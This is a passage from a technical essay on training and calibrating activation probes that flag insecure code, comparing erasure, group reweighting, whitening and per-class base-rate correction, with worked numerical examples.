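Merely shrinking the unwanted directions doesn't work, because a newly trained probe can scale them back up. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.928 both before and after such a filter. It also stresses that LEACE and iterative projection only reduce what a linear probe can read, so a nonlinear probe may still be able to read the information.

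Erasure can also remove part of the insecurity signal, because the gap between two classes' averages includes some of that signal when their insecure rates differ. For deserialization and certificate validation, the gap is a_D − a_C + 0.8d_D − 0.2d_C, and LEACE would give the two classes the same average even though one contains a higher share of insecure code. Computing the averages with weights of 1/n(label, cell) avoids this, so erasure works best after reweighting, not as a substitute for it.

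The best evidence that erasure can help comes from human languages. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased language from vectors that represent Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian. Searches for a summary's counterpart in another language then became more accurate in every case but one, where they were already perfect. The paper warns that erasure may still damage information that other tasks need.

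### How well balancing works in practice

Balancing by group helps a lot on standard image benchmarks. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that methods with access to group labels, including subsampling and reweighting, improve on ordinary training by more than methods that have to guess the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports results for rebalancing on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos where the background usually matches the type of bird. In a single run with estimated groups, rebalancing raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered it on the common groups by one or two points.

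Balancing by label alone is less useful. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tried it on probes for harmful content. On one dataset, AUC rose by 0.004 on the same model but fell from 0.750 to 0.729 when the probe was transferred to another model. On a second dataset, AUC fell slightly in both cases. Weighting the two labels equally mostly changes the constant b, which AUC ignores, so these results are not evidence against balancing within cells.

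*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes whitening, which needs no group labels. The paper shows that the usual penalty on large weights biases a probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. If λ is the variance along a direction and v the weight on it after rescaling to equal variance, the penalty is v²/λ. For the same v, a direction with 100 times the variance therefore incurs one hundredth of the penalty. Class and language are probably encoded along such high-variance directions. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which removes this advantage.

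In their simulation, a shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training samples and 50% of the test samples. With fewer noise features than samples, whitening brought test accuracy close to 100%. But the real feature in that simulation was nearly perfect, and insecurity is much harder to read. Their theorem covers the case with more noise features than samples, where the weight on the shortcut relative to the real feature, ignoring differences in scale, is

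ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

Here ρ is 0.8 and σ is the noise in both features. The ratio is 2% with the simulation's σ of 0.1. It rises to 73% with a σ of 2, which would give the real feature an AUC of 0.76. Whitening helps when a shortcut's only advantage is its size, but a probe will still use class if class predicts the label and the real signal is weak.

### The case for using class

A code reviewer has little reason to want any of this. Suppose the reviewer can read 1,000 of the 4,000 samples, and a balanced probe has normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.70 both within and between classes.

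| How the reviewer chooses | Insecure samples found |
|---|---|
| At random | About 510 |
| Balanced probe | About 730 |
| Class alone | 880 |
| Balanced probe and class | About 930 |

A reviewer who ignored class would find about 200 fewer flaws. Snoek and colleagues accept this argument in their own field. They write that if the only goal is accurate prediction, any information correlated with the target helps, provided the correlation also holds in the population where people will use the predictor.

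Production systems have the same goal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe uses the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, which does not depend on why the probe works. Some false alarms are weighted most heavily.

The table also shows the argument's weakness. Choosing by class alone means reading all the log-injection code, which requires no probe, so the probe contributes only the last 50 flaws. A reviewer who chooses by class also never reaches the 300 insecure samples in SQL injection and cryptography. The balanced probe alone would find about 110 of them.

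### Adding the rates back

The reviewer doesn't have to train a separate probe to use class. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a sample from cell g is insecure are

P(insecure | h, g) / P(secure | h, g) = [P(h | insecure, g) / P(h | secure, g)] × p_g / (1 − p_g)

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the activation, and the second is the cell's base rate. In balanced training data p_g is 0.5, so the second factor is 1 and the probe's output q estimates the evidence alone. Taking logarithms, with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), gives the prior correction:

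logit(corrected) = logit(q) + logit(p_g)

Suppose the balanced probe outputs a probability of 0.70, which is 0.85 in log-odds. For cross-site scripting, where 85% of the code is insecure, the correction adds 1.73, giving 2.58, or a probability of 0.93. For cryptography, where 13% is insecure, it subtracts 1.90, and the probability falls to 0.26.

If the class is uncertain, the reviewer can average the corrected probabilities. Code equally likely to belong to either class would get about 0.59.

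Keeping the probe's evidence separate from the base rates also makes it easier to account for harm. At a probe output of 0.70, a log-injection sample has a corrected probability of 0.94 and an SQL injection sample has one of 0.32. If the reviewer considers a missed SQL injection three times as harmful, the SQL sample ranks higher, with a harm-weighted score of 0.97 against 0.94.

The correction assumes that the probe's probabilities are accurate within each cell. A researcher should check this, because the probabilities can be accurate on average and still be too high in one class and too low in another. The correction also assumes that the probabilities don't already reflect the rates. If a probe trained on unbalanced data outputs 0.93 for the cross-site scripting sample, adding 1.73 to the log-odds again would raise the probability to 0.99.

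### Class as a base rate and class as context

Critics of balancing can also argue that weakness class is part of what makes code insecure, since the same MD5 call can be a flaw in one program and harmless in another.

The objection is sound, but it concerns a different use of class from the one that balancing discourages. A probe can use class as a base rate, which adds the same amount to the score of every sample in a cell, or as context, which changes which features count as evidence. Balanced training removes the reward for using class as a base rate but still allows the probe to use it as context. Separate probes for each class, such as those of Yan and Yao or of Sternfeld and colleagues, use class only as context, since each one looks for its own evidence. A single neural-network probe trained on balanced data could do the same. Erasure is riskier because it may remove the context along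 with the base rate.

A probe can use class as context and still support the claim that the model represents insecurity, as long as it separates secure from insecure code within each cell. Accuracy that comes from base rates doesn't support the claim, because the identity-only baseline has those too. *CG-Probes* (2026) makes the same point about grading patients' questions to a hospital. Questions about liver metastases differ from questions about parking on every scale, so a probe could predict the grade from the topic. To prevent this, the paper pairs questions on the same topic and tests on topics absent from training.

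Snoek and colleagues put the general point well: "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound."

### When the rates change

A new model or set of prompts can change the insecure rates quickly. Suppose a new model writes insecure code in 30% of cross-site scripting tasks instead of 85%. Adjusting a balanced output of 0.70 with the old rate still gives 0.93, but the correct probability is now 0.50. The reviewer would expect nearly all such samples to be insecure, when half of them are secure.

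The ranking can also fail. If the rates for cross-site scripting and log injection both fell to 10%, while SQL injection stayed at 17% and cryptography at 13%, the old order of the classes would go from being an excellent predictor to having an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

A balanced probe with a separate correction is easier to repair than a probe with the old rates built into its weights. The reviewer only has to replace one number per cell, assuming that insecure and secure code in the cell each produce activations similar to those they produced before. With 100 newly labelled samples and a measured rate of 30%, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%, which puts the corrected probability for an output of 0.70 between 0.38 and 0.60. This estimate is rough, but far better than the 0.93 obtained with the old rate.

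The new labels have to come from a random sample of each cell. If reviewers label only the code the probe ranks highest, the measured rates will be too high, and the lowest-ranked classes will get no new labels.
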